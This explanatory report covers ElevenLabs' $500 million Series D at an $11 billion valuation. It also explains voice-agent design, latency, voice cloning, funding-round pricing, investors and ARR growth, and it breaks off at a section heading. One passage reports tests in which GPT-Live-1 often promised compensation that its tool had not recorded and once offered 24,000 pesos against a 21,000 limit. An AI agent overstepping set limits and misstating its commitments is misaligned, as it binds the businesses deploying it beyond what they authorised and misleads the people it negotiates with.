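# ElevenLabs' $500 Million Funding Round at an $11 Billion Valuation, and the Voice AI Rounds of Early 2026

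## How voice AI works and how a funding round sets a price

On 4 February 2026 ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices and voice agents, announced it had raised $500 million at a valuation of $11 billion. The round, its Series D, more than tripled the price investors had put on the company a year earlier.

Voice AI is software that recognises speech, generates it or uses it to hold a conversation. ElevenLabs began in 2022 with text to speech, which turns written text into spoken audio. It has since added speech to text, which does the reverse, and voice agents, which hold spoken conversations and can carry out tasks during them, such as booking an appointment. Deepgram, LiveKit, Parloa and Decagon, which all raised large sums in January 2026, sell voice agents or parts for them.

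### One phone call, from end to end

When a patient calls a clinic to move an appointment and a voice agent answers, the telephone network carries her voice to a server at 8,000 samples a second, far fewer than in a studio recording. A program on the server, called the orchestrator, receives the audio in slices of about 20 milliseconds (ms) and passes data between the models that do the rest of the work.

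A speech-to-text model transcribes a speaker's words while she is still talking. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at Salesforce that uses Deepgram's Nova-3 model for this step. Nova-3 sends back provisional text, revises it as more audio arrives and then marks a version as final, and the agent passes only that version to the next step.

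Meanwhile the system has to work out whether the caller has finished speaking. The simplest detector waits for a fixed stretch of silence, usually around 500 ms according to *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* (2025) from Twilio, a company that connects phone calls to software. A shorter wait makes the agent respond faster, but it also makes the agent interrupt callers who pause to think. In LiveKit's example, a caller says "I want to book a flight to... uh... New York", and a silence timer may fire before the caller names the city. Newer detectors are small trained models that also take account of intonation and whether the sentence is complete. They shorten the typical wait, but occasionally they cause a long one by wrongly predicting more speech, which leaves the line silent until a timeout.

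A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, then receives the transcript and the clinic's instructions and writes a reply. If the reply depends on the appointment diary, the model first writes a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software runs on the clinic's database. The software returns the result to the model, which then writes the reply. A text-to-speech model turns the reply into audio, and the server streams it to the patient's phone.

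Much of the speed comes from overlapping these steps. The language model produces text a fragment at a time, and a buffer sends each sentence to the text-to-speech model as soon as it is complete, so the patient hears the first sentence while the second is still being generated. Qiu and colleagues estimate that transcription, text generation and speech synthesis would take about 1,600 ms if run one after another, and about 900 ms with the overlap.

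### How long the caller waits

Latency is the delay between the end of a caller's speech and the start of the reply. Human conversation sets a standard that is hard to match. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) cites research on ten languages in which the most common gap between speakers was 0 to 200 ms.

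An estimate of the delay in the patient's call can start from the median latencies in Hugging Face's *The Voice Agent Latency Playbook*, which cover 23 turns without tool calls on a chain of Deepgram transcription, a small language model and a small text-to-speech model. The telephone network adds roughly 500 ms, according to Lukacsy and Jain's *Building voice AI that can keep up with real conversations*. The tool call adds further delay, which was 0.9 to 1.1 seconds in tests by Popoca Moran and colleagues.

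| Step | Delay (ms) | Running total (ms) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Confirming that the caller has finished | 554 | 554 |
| Language model, to its first fragment of text | 566 | 1,120 |
| Text to speech, to its first audio | 243 | 1,363 |
| Telephone network | about 500 | about 1,860 |
| One tool call | about 1,000 | about 2,860 |

Transcription has no row because it runs during the wait for the end of the turn. In tests by Popoca Moran and colleagues, it finished before that wait ended in more than 99 percent of replies. The first three rows add up to slightly less than the 1,392 ms that Hugging Face recorded for the whole turn, since the medians of separate stages need not add up to the median of the total. The telephone row is the least certain. Twilio's design target of 1,115 ms for a complete turn leaves only 230 ms for the journey between the caller's phone and the agent platform.

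Published latency figures often leave out part of the caller's wait. Qiu and colleagues report 755 ms for their agent, which includes 296 ms for the language model to start, 143 ms to complete a first sentence and 316 ms for the speech. But their program starts this process only after 700 ms of silence, so a caller would wait nearly a second and a half.

Popoca Moran and colleagues avoided this problem by timing from the listener's end. Their program played recorded lines of a Spanish-speaking haulier to agents negotiating freight rates, and logged when a reply became audible. They tested two chains, one built on LiveKit's software and the other on Pipecat, an open-source rival. Both used Deepgram for transcription and ElevenLabs for speech. The LiveKit chain took a median of 2.1 seconds to reply without a tool call and 3.2 seconds with one, while the Pipecat chain took 1.8 and 2.8 seconds.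 One reply in twenty took more than 4.5 seconds. These times exclude any delay added by a telephone network. LiveKit's own latency figures were too low by 22 percent, and Pipecat's by 9 percent.

### One model in place of the chain

A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio without separate transcription and synthesis stages. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) argues for such models on the grounds that every handoff between stages adds delay and risks losing the conversation's timing and rhythm. GPT-Live-1, on sale to developers since September 2026, can listen while it speaks and passes harder reasoning and tool calls to a separate text model.

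The advantage in delay is small so far. GPT-Live-1, the third system in the freight tests, had a median delay of 2,445 ms, 171 ms less than the quicker chain and within the margin of error. Without tool calls, that chain was faster. OpenAI advertises 0.8 seconds, and the model's own timestamps match that figure, but the listener waited about 1.4 seconds more while audio passed through the network and OpenAI's service. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven agents of both designs in 3,300 simulated calls to a bank and also found no clear split between the designs. Nine of the eleven had median delays between 1.2 and 2.4 seconds. Delay also depends on the length of the question. In *TASTE2* (2026), ChatGPT's voice mode took 1,056 ms to start answering a four-second question and 2,240 ms to start answering a minute-long one.

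In the freight tests, the designs differed more clearly in accuracy. The chains' transcripts got about 13 percent of spoken sums of money wrong, compared with 3 percent for GPT-Live-1. When the haulier corrected himself from 18,000 pesos to 18,500, the chains mostly kept using 18,000. They also tended to stop at a murmured "ok" and treat it as an answer, which led them to register a deal in 5 of 30 calls. The tests used one speaker and one transcription model on default settings, and a developer could add safeguards against both faults.

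A chain is easier to control than a single model. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can read the text that passes between the stages and find where an error arose. A single model's intermediate decisions are harder to inspect. In 61 of 77 calls, GPT-Live-1 also promised the haulier some compensation that the tool had not recorded, compared with 16 and 20 calls for the chains. It once offered 24,000 pesos when the limit was 21,000.

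Cost depends at least as much on who assembles the system as on its design. For calls that mostly lasted a minute or two, Meyer and colleagues estimated model fees of 4.5 to 4.8 cents a call for chains run on a customer's own servers, 11 to 15 cents for chains on a hosted platform, and 1.6 to 7.4 cents for speech-to-speech models. OpenAI charges 5 cents a minute for GPT-Live-1, excluding the text model behind it. The design also affects ElevenLabs' and Deepgram's businesses, because developers who build a chain can buy the voice and the transcript from separate suppliers, while those who use a single model have much less reason to.

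### How software makes a voice, and copies one

Digital audio is a long list of numbers, often 24,000 for each second of synthetic speech. Predicting them one by one is slow, so many current text-to-speech models work on a compressed form of sound. A network called a neural codec learns to compress each fraction of a second into a few tokens, which are entries in a fixed catalogue of sound patterns, and to rebuild the sound from them. A second of speech becomes roughly a hundred tokens, and a model can learn to generate speech much as a language model generates text.

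Developers train such a model on many recordings with their transcripts. To read out a new sentence, the model takes the text and the audio tokens produced so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats, while the codec turns the tokens back into sound. Qiu and colleagues describe an open model, Orpheus, whose makers retrained a language model from Meta's Llama family to produce audio tokens this way. Because the program usually picks each token partly at random, two readings of the same line differ a little. Other designs start from random noise and refine a whole stretch of sound at once. Commercial vendors seldom publish the details of their designs.

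Voice cloning, which makes a synthetic voice that imitates a particular person, requires little beyond an ordinary speech-generation model. Recordings rarely change speaker in the middle of a sentence, so a model trained on thousands of speakers learns to continue in whatever voice it is given. A developer can place a short recording of a person, converted to tokens, before the new text, and the most probable continuation is that text in the person's voice. Some systems first reduce the recording to a list of numbers that describes the voice and give the model that list instead. A few seconds of audio can be enough. For a closer match, the vendor trains the model further on a longer recording, perhaps half an hour. These methods generate new audio instead of pasting together recorded words, so a clone can produce sentences that the person never spoke.

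### Who sells which part

Some companies sell the models. Deepgram (2026) offers developers speech to text, text to speech and a model that detects when a speaker has finished their turn, and ElevenLabs also sells its voices to developers. Others sell infrastructure. LiveKit supplies software for building agents, runs a network of data centres that carries the audio, links that network to the telephone system and routes requests between model providers. Parloa and Decagon sell finished customer service agents to businesses that would rather not build their own.

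The layers overlap a good deal. ElevenLabs also has a platform for company voice agents and a studio for people who make audio and video. When Deepgram announced its January round, it also disclosed that it had bought OfOne, which makes drive-through ordering agents. Suppliers can therefore compete with their own customers. One of the freight agents ran on LiveKit's software with models from Deepgram, OpenAI and ElevenLabs, and three of those four companies also sell something that could replace most of the chain.

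### How a round sets a price

A venture round is a sale of shares in a private company at an agreed price. Multiplying that price by the number of shares gives the company's valuation. Suppose a company with 8 million shares sells investors 2 million new ones at $60 each. It receives $120 million and now has 10 million shares. Its valuation is $480 million "pre-money", counting only the old shares, and $600 million "post-money", which includes the new cash.

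A founder with 4 million shares owned 50 percent of the company before the round and owns 40 percent after it, a reduction called dilution. An early investor with 1.6 million shares would go from 20 percent to 16 percent. Many early investors negotiate pro-rata rights, which let them buy enough of each new issue to keep their percentage. The investor in this example would need to buy 400,000 shares for $24 million. Buying more than that is called "super pro-rata", a term ElevenLabs used to describe two of its backers.

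The invented company has $120 million of new money to spend, and the other $480 million of its valuation is an estimate of what its existing shares are worth. Likewise, ElevenLabs' $500 million round is about 4.5% of its $11 billion valuation, and the rest is the estimated value of its existing shares.

That estimate also assumes that all shares are alike, and usually they are not. Venture investors normally buy preferred stock, which carries rights that the common stock of founders and employees lacks. Suppose the new investors can either take back their $120 million before other holders receive anything, or convert to common stock and split the proceeds equally per share. Suppose also that none of the older shares has this right. If a buyer then pays $360 million for the company, the new investors take back their $120 million, because converting would get them only a fifth of the price,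 or $72 million. The remaining $240 million goes to the other 8 million shares at $30 each, half of what the headline valuation implied.

In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2017) estimated the effect by applying a pricing model to share terms from the legal filings of 135 American private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. Reported post-money valuations averaged 48 percent above fair value, and for 14 of the companies they were more than 100 percent above it. The sample predates the AI boom and fair value here is a model's estimate, but the direction of the error doesn't depend on either, because the price of a protected share overstates the value of an unprotected one.

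A single round can also have two prices. If the invented company sold 1 million shares at $20 to a famous lead investor and another million at $100 to everyone else, it would still collect $120 million and have 10 million shares, but it could announce a valuation of $1 billion by applying the $100 price to every share. Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream* reports that Starcloud, a startup that plans data centres in space, announced a valuation of $1.1 billion after selling the first part of its round at a $250 million valuation, according to two people familiar with the deal.

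All these examples are primary sales, in which the company issues the shares and receives the money. In a secondary sale, existing holders sell their shares and the company receives nothing. A tender offer is an organised secondary sale in which employees or other holders may sell at a set price. If employees of the invented company sold 250,000 shares at $72, they would receive $18 million, and the headline valuation would rise to $720 million even though the company raised no new capital. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, notes that the September 2026 offer valuing ElevenLabs at $22 billion was a tender offer.

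### Annual recurring revenue

To judge whether a valuation is high, investors in young software companies usually compare it with annual recurring revenue, or ARR. This is current subscription and contract income scaled to a year, and it differs from the revenue that the company earned over the past year. In its simplest form:

ARR = recurring revenue in the latest month × 12

A contract with a yearly fee counts toward ARR at that fee. If the invented company has 250 customers who each pay $10,000 a month, its ARR is $30 million. Its post-money valuation of $600 million is then 20 times ARR, a ratio called a revenue multiple.

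No accounting standard defines ARR, and Fortune (2025) concluded that what it measures depends on who is measuring. ARR can also mean annualised run-rate revenue, which, as *How VCs and founders use inflated ‘ARR’ to crown AI startups* (2026) explains, extends all the revenue of one period over twelve months. Suppose the invented company also billed $500,000 last month for a one-off project. Its run-rate would be $36 million and the multiple would drop to about 17, although nobody has promised to order such a project again. An unusually busy month would similarly inflate the run-rate of a voice company that bills by the minute. In a cruder case, an employee of one startup told the same publication that the company's marketing put ARR at $50 million when the books, which investors could see, showed $42 million.

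## The ElevenLabs Series D: terms, investors and share sales

Mati Staniszewski and Piotr Dabkowski, friends since secondary school in Warsaw, founded ElevenLabs in 2022. Polish television traditionally shows foreign films with a single narrator, who reads every character's lines in a flat tone over the original soundtrack. The founders wanted software that could dub films with a distinct voice for each actor. *ElevenLabs IPO*, a page on Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, also describes film and television dubbing as the company's starting point.

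According to *目标估值2200亿！曝英国AI语音创企寻求新融资* (杨, 2026), Staniszewski studied mathematics at Imperial College London and worked as a deployment engineer at the data company Palantir. He also held product jobs at Opera Software and at BlackRock, an asset manager that later bought ElevenLabs shares. Dabkowski studied engineering at Oxford, took a further degree at Cambridge and, according to Forge, worked on machine learning at Google. They released their first model in January 2023, and HLTH's *ElevenLabs Raises $500M Series D Led by Sequoia at $11B Valuation* (2026) dates the company's launch to the same month.

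By early 2026 ElevenLabs had three product lines. Businesses use ElevenAgents to build, test and monitor voice and chat agents. ElevenCreative is a studio for producing and translating audio in more than seventy languages. Developers use ElevenAPI to put the company's models into their own products. ElevenLabs named Deutsche Telekom, Square, Revolut and the Ukrainian government as users of the agents, and Duolingo, NVIDIA and TIME as users of the studio. Its API customers included Meta, Epic Games, Salesforce, MasterClass and Harvey. The company said platforms using the API reach more than a billion people, but that figure counts its customers' audiences, many of whom may never hear an ElevenLabs voice.

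Robinhood's *Investment Thesis* (2026) describes how ElevenLabs moved from individual creators finding the product and signing up by themselves to sales staff selling it to large companies. Much of the new money was meant for the business with large companies.

### The February announcement

Sequoia Capital led the $500 million round, and its partner Andrew Reed joined the board. Sequoia had already invested in ElevenLabs' $80 million Series B in January 2024, which Andreessen Horowitz led (Fortune, 2024). Andreessen Horowitz and ICONIQ co-led the Series C a year later, and both invested again in February 2026.

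ElevenLabs wrote that Andreessen Horowitz "quadrupled down" and ICONIQ "tripled down". HLTH took this to mean that the firms had quadrupled and tripled their investments, but ElevenLabs gave no dollar figure for either. It also described both firms' participation as "super pro-rata", which means that each raised its percentage of the company.

Three venture firms invested in ElevenLabs for the first time: Lightspeed Venture Partners, Evantic Capital and BOND. Existing shareholders BroadLight, NFDG, Valor Capital, AMP Coalition and Smash Capital also took part. The mix of new and existing investors affects how reliable the price is as evidence of the company's value. Existing shareholders pay more for new shares when the price is high, but that price also raises the reported value of the shares they already own. The three new investors had no older shares to mark up, and ElevenLabs did not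 say how much of the $500 million came from them.

ElevenLabs planned to spend the money on ElevenAgents, on research and on sales teams in 14 cities from Warsaw to São Paulo. The research would cover dubbing, conversational models that handle emotion, and what the company calls "audio general intelligence", a term it did not define. It did not say how it would divide the money among these uses, and it gave no timetable.

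Staniszewski said in the announcement that the company was building "toward IPO and beyond". An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange, and it would require ElevenLabs to publish audited accounts. 杨 reports that Staniszewski told Bloomberg in November that he wanted the company to be ready by 2028 but had no date for the listing. Another private round may come first. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation* that it could start in early 2027.

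ElevenLabs put its total funding at $781 million, which matches the sum of its five rounds: about $2 million in January 2023, $19 million that May, $80 million in January 2024, $180 million in January 2025 and $500 million in February 2026. Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that advised on the last two rounds, gave a total of $281 million after the first four, which also matches. Forge's more exact total is $780.55 million.

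### How much of the company the money bought

The $500 million bought about 4.5 percent of ElevenLabs if the $11 billion valuation is post-money. If it is pre-money, the stake was about 4.3 percent and the company was worth $11.5 billion after the round. ElevenLabs, Wilson Sonsini and Bloomberg's *AI Startup ElevenLabs More Than Triples Valuation to $11 Billion* (2026) did not specify which. Post-money is more likely because headline valuations are usually post-money. Forge also labels the figure that way, but it uses the same column heading for every round on its page.

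Forge also breaks the round into four classes of share, sold at four prices.

| Class | Price per share | Discount to D-1 | Shares | Amount raised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Series D-1 | $54.18 | none | 8,628,399 | $467.5 million |
| Series D-4 | $48.76 | 10% | 302,057 | $14.7 million |
| Series D-3 | $43.34 | 20% | 201,381 | $8.7 million |
| Series D-2 | $42.14 | 22% | 215,397 | $9.1 million |
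| Whole round | $53.49 on average | 1.3% | 9,347,234 | $500.0 million |

Forge does not explain why some classes were cheaper, and it lists the same investors for all four, so it is unclear which investors got a discount. Discounts of exactly 10 and 20 percent are common with convertible notes and similar contracts, in which an investor pays early and receives discounted shares in the next round. If ElevenLabs used such contracts, some of the $32.5 million raised from the cheaper classes reached the company before February.

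The discounted shares brought in only 6.5 percent of the money, unlike in the two-price deals that Newcomer described. Applying the average price to every share would lower the valuation from $11 billion to about $10.9 billion.

Dividing $11 billion by $54.18 gives about 203 million shares, a count that would normally include unexercised staff options. The 9.35 million new shares are 4.6 percent of the company if the 203 million includes them and 4.4 percent if it does not. Both percentages are slightly higher than those calculated from dollar amounts, because the discounted buyers received more shares for their money.

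Comparing share counts with the previous round doesn't settle whether the $11 billion valuation is pre-money or post-money. At the Series C price of $17.47, a post-money valuation of $3.3 billion implies 189 million shares. If the $11 billion is post-money, ElevenLabs added about 5 million shares in the year between the rounds, besides those sold in the Series D, most likely for staff. If it is pre-money, the company added about 14 million. A company that is hiring quickly could have issued either number.

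The round diluted existing shareholders only slightly. Someone who owned 1 percent of ElevenLabs beforehand owned a little over 0.95 percent afterwards. The round accounted for nearly two-thirds of all the money the company had raised by then.

The new shares also carry a liquidation preference of one times the purchase price, according to Forge. Like the investors in the invented company, their holders can either take their money back or convert to common stock. If a buyer paid $5.5 billion, half the headline valuation, an equal split would give every share about $27.10. The Series D investors would instead take back their $500 million, and everyone else would get about $25.80 a share.

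At that price the protection costs the other shareholders little, because Series D is a small part of the company. Staff would fare worse if the company's value collapsed. Forge lists the same right, with the same rank, for the earlier rounds, so investors could claim up to the first $781 million of a sale before common stock received anything.

### The Robinhood fund's purchase

The best check on the price comes from Robinhood Ventures Fund I, a buyer that has to publish accounts. The fund owns stakes in private companies, and its own shares have traded on the New York Stock Exchange since 6 March 2026. Schwartz (2026) explains in *Robinhood wants everyone to be able to invest in hot startups* that it is a closed-end fund, so holders can sell their shares to one another but can't return them to Robinhood in exchange for the underlying assets.

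On 12 March the fund bought $19,999,971.34 of ElevenLabs' Series D preferred stock in what Robinhood (2026) described as a primary transaction. The fund's audited annual report lists 369,156 shares of Series D-1 (Robinhood, 2026), which works out to $54.18 a share, the same as Forge's figure for that class.

So a buyer with no earlier stake paid the full headline price five weeks after the announcement. That is better evidence than a press release, though the buyer had its own reasons to want the shares. Robinhood markets the fund as a way for ordinary people to own famous startups and earns a management fee on its assets. Its published case for the investment is based on product quality, sales execution and large markets, and includes no revenue figure or argument that $11 billion was a fair price.

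The fund's $20 million bought about 0.18 percent of ElevenLabs. On 31 March the fund's shares closed at $26.54, while the assets behind each share were worth $24.05. At those prices, an investor who bought $1,000 of fund shares indirectly got about $28 of ElevenLabs stock. More than half of the fund's assets were still in money market funds.

The fund must also value its holding at the end of each quarter. At 31 March it used the purchase price. Robinhood's *Q2 ‘26 Market Insights* (2026) again showed fair value and cost both at $20 million at 30 June, rounded to the nearest million. In the same quarter the fund raised its valuations of Ramp and Airwallex well above cost.

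The unchanged figure is not independent evidence for the $11 billion valuation, because fund staff estimate fair value mainly from recent deals in the same company's shares. In the notes to its June schedule, Robinhood (2026) lists two inputs for valuing its preferred stock, the price of an earlier transaction and movements in the market. For ElevenLabs, the obvious earlier transaction was the Series D. Schwartz points out that venture firms may see a private company's finances but the fund's shareholders will not, and the fund warns in its prospectus that the value of its investments is uncertain.

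The fund's policy gives most weight to "hard events", such as financing rounds with outside investors and company-run tender offers. ElevenLabs' September tender offer at $22 billion is one, and it came after the June valuation. Applying the September price in full would roughly double the holding's value to $40 million. The fund could reasonably choose a lower figure, because a tender offer may involve a different class of stock from the one it owns.

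### The third close

Companies often close a funding round in stages, with later investors joining on the same terms. On 5 May ElevenLabs (2026) announced the third close of the Series D. The new institutional investors were BlackRock, Wellington, D.E. Shaw and Schroders. ElevenLabs also named NVIDIA, Salesforce, Santander, KPN and Deutsche Telekom as corporate investors, along with more than 30 actors, musicians, athletes and entertainment executives, including Jamie Foxx, Eva Longoria and *Squid Game* creator Hwang Dong-hyuk. It presented the Robinhood fund as a way for its users to invest.

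The round had passed $550 million by then, according to Tech.eu's *ElevenLabs adds BlackRock, Nvidia and Jamie Foxx to $550M+ Series D* (2026). That lifts ElevenLabs' total funding above $830 million. If the extra $50 million bought shares at $54.18 each, the round's investors together own about 5 percent of the company. These totals exclude the employees' $100 million tender offer, which ElevenLabs announced in the same post.

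Bloomberg's *Jamie Foxx, Squid Game Creator Invest in AI Startup ElevenLabs* (2026) reported that the new investors had joined the round that valued the company at $11 billion. On those terms, they paid February's price even though the company's reported ARR had grown by more than 40 percent since December. Some of them may have agreed to invest months before, because ElevenLabs had promised in February to name further investors later that month, and Tech.eu notes that NVIDIA's investment was already known. The May announcement is therefore weak evidence of what investors thought ElevenLabs was worth in May.

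ElevenLabs also did not disclose how much each investor put in, or how much came from asset managers, who invest for a return, and how much from entertainers, who may have other reasons to buy a small stake. The amounts could be very unequal. ElevenLabs told performers that controlling their voices and extending them into new languages would bring them new income. It is also trying to win business in Hollywood, where Foxx's or Longoria's name is useful to it however much they invested.

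### Customers who own shares

In May, ElevenLabs described NVIDIA, Salesforce, Santander, KPN and Deutsche Telekom as customers who were "now investing", though several had invested before. Forge lists Salesforce's venture arm in the Series B of January 2024, and the venture arms of Deutsche Telekom and KPN in the Series C a year later.

In its February announcement, ElevenLabs named 12 customers under its three products. Three of them, Deutsche Telekom, Salesforce and NVIDIA, either owned shares already or appeared as investors by May. ElevenLabs listed Deutsche Telekom first among its examples of rapid adoption by large businesses and did not mention that Deutsche Telekom held a stake.

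A customer has good reasons to invest in a supplier. Deutsche Telekom has put an ElevenLabs agent into its telephone network, where callers can call on it for help or live translation. A company that builds a service on another company's models is exposed if the supplier raises prices or sells itself to a competitor. Owning shares offsets some of that risk, because the customer gets part of the gain if the supplier profits at the customer's expense. An investor may also hear about product plans earlier and have more say in them.

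When a customer invests in its supplier, the supplier gains cash, a well-known name for its sales staff to cite and an ally inside the customer's organisation. Karine Peters, who runs Deutsche Telekom's investment arm, is quoted in the May post calling ElevenLabs "a category leader", but Deutsche Telekom is a shareholder and benefits if other people believe that.

Customers with stakes of a plausible size would lose money by buying services they don't need just to raise the value of their shares. The February valuation was about 33 times the $330 million ARR that ElevenLabs reported at the time. If investors kept paying that multiple, an extra $1 million a year in spending by a customer would add $33 million to the valuation. A customer that owned 0.18 percent of the company, as the Robinhood fund does, would gain about $60,000.

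ElevenLabs has much more to gain, because at the same multiple each new dollar of ARR supports $33 of valuation. That gives the company a reason to offer a friendly investor a generous discount, a free trial or favourable terms on the shares in exchange for a contract it can announce. No public evidence shows that it did so, but contract prices are private, so an outsider couldn't tell.

The main weakness of these purchases as evidence is that the buyers are also investors in ElevenLabs. A company with no stake that chooses ElevenLabs over Deepgram or OpenAI has presumably compared quality and price. Deutsche Telekom may have done the same, but it also had a reason to favour a supplier it partly owns, so its choice is a poorer guide to what other telephone companies will do. NVIDIA's case is even harder to interpret because it sells the chips on which most AI companies train and run their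 models, so money may flow between it and ElevenLabs in both directions.

A customer's purchase is good evidence of demand if it came before the investment, since the customer chose the product first and liked it enough to buy shares. ElevenLabs has not disclosed the dates of these contracts or how much of its ARR comes from shareholders. If that amount is small, the overlap between customers and investors matters mostly for publicity. If Deutsche Telekom and Salesforce are among its largest accounts, less of the growth in ARR may reflect demand from independent buyers.

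## ElevenLabs' revenue and profit

ElevenLabs does not publish accounts for the whole group. Outsiders have to rely on its ARR, which the company tends to announce when it passes a round number, and on one Forbes estimate of its profit.

### From $100 million to $700 million

ElevenLabs' ARR had reached $200 million by 8 September 2025, according to the podcast episode *ElevenLabs CEO & Co-Founder, Mati Staniszewski* (20VC, 2025). Staniszewski said the first $100 million had taken 20 months and the second had taken ten. In January 2026 the company posted that it had closed 2025 at over $330 million, and Staniszewski said the latest increase had taken five months, according to *ElevenLabs rockets to $330 million in annual revenue* (Gülen, 2026).

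The three intervals add up to 35 months, and counting back from the end of December 2025 gives the end of January 2023. ElevenLabs released its first model that month, so the account is at least consistent. By this count, the company would have reached $100 million at about the end of September 2024 and $200 million at about the end of July 2025, some weeks before the podcast. Asplund's outside estimate of $90 million in October 2024, in *ElevenLabs at $90M ARR*, roughly agrees with the first date.

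On 5 May 2026 ElevenLabs announced that it had passed $500 million within the first four months of the year. Sacra's *ElevenLabs* dates the $600 million mark to June. At a live podcast in Paris in July, the host suggested a figure near $600 million and Staniszewski did not dispute it, according to The Next Web's *ElevenLabs’ CEO on hitting ~$600m revenue and outrunning the AI labs*. The company itself reported $600 million in September, according to Stanciuc. The latest figure, $700 million in November, comes from one person who spoke to Bloomberg, and ElevenLabs declined to comment. Sacra also gives $700 million for November, but it may be relying on the same report.

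| Date | ARR | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---:|---|
| About September 2024 | $100 million | Staniszewski's intervals, counted back |
| About July 2025 | $200 million | The same; announced on 20VC in September 2025 |
| End of December 2025 | over $330 million, later $350 million | ElevenLabs, in January and May 2026 |
| End of March 2026 | about $450 million | Sacra's estimate |
| End of April 2026 | over $500 million | ElevenLabs, in May 2026 |
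| June 2026 | $600 million | Sacra's estimate; ElevenLabs gave the figure in September |
| November 2026 | $700 million | One person speaking to Bloomberg, reported by Stanciuc |

ElevenLabs has given two figures for its ARR at the end of 2025. Its February announcement repeated an earlier figure of "over $330 million", but in May it wrote that it had ended the year with $350 million, and it gave no reason for the change. Both statements can be true, but a company about to raise $500 million had little reason to understate its ARR by $20 million. It may have added contracts that it counted late, or changed what it includes in ARR. The higher starting point reduces its growth over the first four months of 2026 from 52 percent to 43 percent. Sacra gives $330 million for the end of the year, but it also says the company added $100 million in the first quarter to reach $450 million, which implies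 a starting point of $350 million.

Growth appears to have slowed since the spring. ARR rose from $350 million at the end of December to $500 million at the end of April, or by about $38 million (9 percent) a month. It then rose by about $29 million (5 percent) a month until late November. These rates are rough because ARR may have been well above $500 million when the company announced "over $500 million," and the November figure comes from one anonymous person.

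The pattern of the slowdown depends on when ElevenLabs reached $600 million. If it did so in June, as Sacra estimates, it added $100 million in two months and then took about five months to add the next $100 million. If it reached $600 million only shortly before reporting it in September, growth slowed over the summer and picked up again in the autumn.

### Why $193 million and $330 million can both be right

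On 1 December 2025 Forbes published a profile of ElevenLabs. The video version, *How a Tiny Polish Startup Became the Multi-Billion Dollar Voice of AI* (2025), gives the company's revenue over the previous twelve months as $193 million. Six weeks later, ElevenLabs announced $330 million.

Most of the difference arises because ARR grew during the year. Each month's revenue is about one-twelfth of ARR at the time, so a year's revenue roughly equals the average ARR during that year. When a company grows fast, that average is well below its ARR at the end of the year. The table below applies this calculation to the twelve months before the Forbes profile, assuming that ARR rose in a straight line between the dates in Staniszewski's account.

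| Period | ARR at start | ARR at end | Revenue earned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| December 2024 to July 2025 (8 months) | $120 million | $200 million | $107 million |
| August to November 2025 (4 months) | $200 million | $304 million | $84 million |
| Whole year | | | $191 million |

The result is within $2 million of Forbes' figure, but the close match is partly luck. Steady percentage growth between the same dates would give about $184 million. Forbes probably also had to use an earlier twelve-month period, since few companies know their November revenue on 1 December. A year ending in October gives $176 million, and one ending in September gives $163 million. Forbes' figure is somewhat higher than those, perhaps because it includes one-off income that ElevenLabs leaves out of ARR. Even the largest of these gaps, $30 million, is much smaller than the $137 million difference between the two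 published figures.

The same method gives revenue of about $207 million for calendar 2025. The distinction is often lost in headlines. Gülen's article, for example, calls the $330 million "annual revenue", which would overstate ElevenLabs' 2025 revenue by more than half.

### What customers pay for

ElevenLabs started with subscriptions for individuals. Sacra describes a free plan with 10,000 characters of text a month, roughly ten minutes of speech, and paid plans for creators from $22 a month. Professional plans start at $99, according to Forbes. Higher tiers include more characters and features such as a more accurate voice clone. Large companies negotiate contracts priced by usage. Music is priced separately, also by usage, and ElevenLabs runs marketplaces where people license their voices or songs.

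A $99 monthly subscription adds $1,188 to ARR and usually continues until the customer cancels. Usage revenue is harder to annualise. Suppose an insurer pays 10 cents a minute for a voice agent that handles a million minutes of calls in a normal month. That is $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million of ARR. After a storm, claims calls push the month's total to 2.5 million minutes, and multiplying that month's bill by twelve gives $3 million. If the other eleven months are normal, the insurer pays $1.35 million over the year.

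Usage income can also fall without any customer cancelling. The insurer could send half its calls to another supplier, or ElevenLabs might have to lower its price. According to Sacra, ElevenLabs cut the price for developers by up to 50 percent when it launched its second music model in May 2026. A developer who got the full cut would have to generate twice as much music for ElevenLabs to earn the same income.

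Usage income has advantages too. It can grow without a new sale, and a company that has connected an agent to its phone lines and customer records will not readily replace it. Large contracts may also include a minimum payment, which is about as dependable as a subscription. ElevenLabs has not disclosed how much of its ARR comes from subscriptions, minimum payments or usage above those minimums, or how it annualises that extra usage. Sacra calls its own estimates "annualized revenue", which suggests the looser run-rate measure.

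### From creators to large companies

ElevenLabs' early customers were authors and YouTubers. When announcing its new finance chief in September, ElevenLabs (2026) reported that large organisations accounted for 55 percent of revenue, up from 40 percent a year earlier. Forbes' video gives "around half" for corporate customers in late 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the 40 percent figure for September 2025, because Forbes was describing the whole year's revenue, most of it earned before September, when the share was presumably even lower. Perhaps Forbes counted smaller companies as corporate customers, or rounded up.

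Applying the percentages to ARR gives rough dollar amounts. Large customers accounted for 40 percent of $200 million in September 2025, or $80 million, and 55 percent of $600 million a year later, or $330 million. Their spending roughly quadrupled and supplied about five-eighths of the growth. Spending by everyone else, including creators, small businesses and independent developers, rose from $120 million to $270 million. This original business lost share only because spending by large customers grew faster.

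This shift makes ElevenLabs' income more stable but more dependent on large customers. A creator on a $22 plan can leave at the end of the month, but thousands would have to leave to affect revenue much. A bank or telephone company is slower to leave but takes far more revenue with it. ElevenLabs (2026) wrote that five of the world's ten largest technology companies, five of the ten largest insurers and four of the ten largest telecoms companies use its technology in daily operations. It did not disclose what any of them pays, and "daily operations" could mean a national helpline or a marketing team with a few subscriptions.

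### Fifty thousand calls or fifteen million conversations

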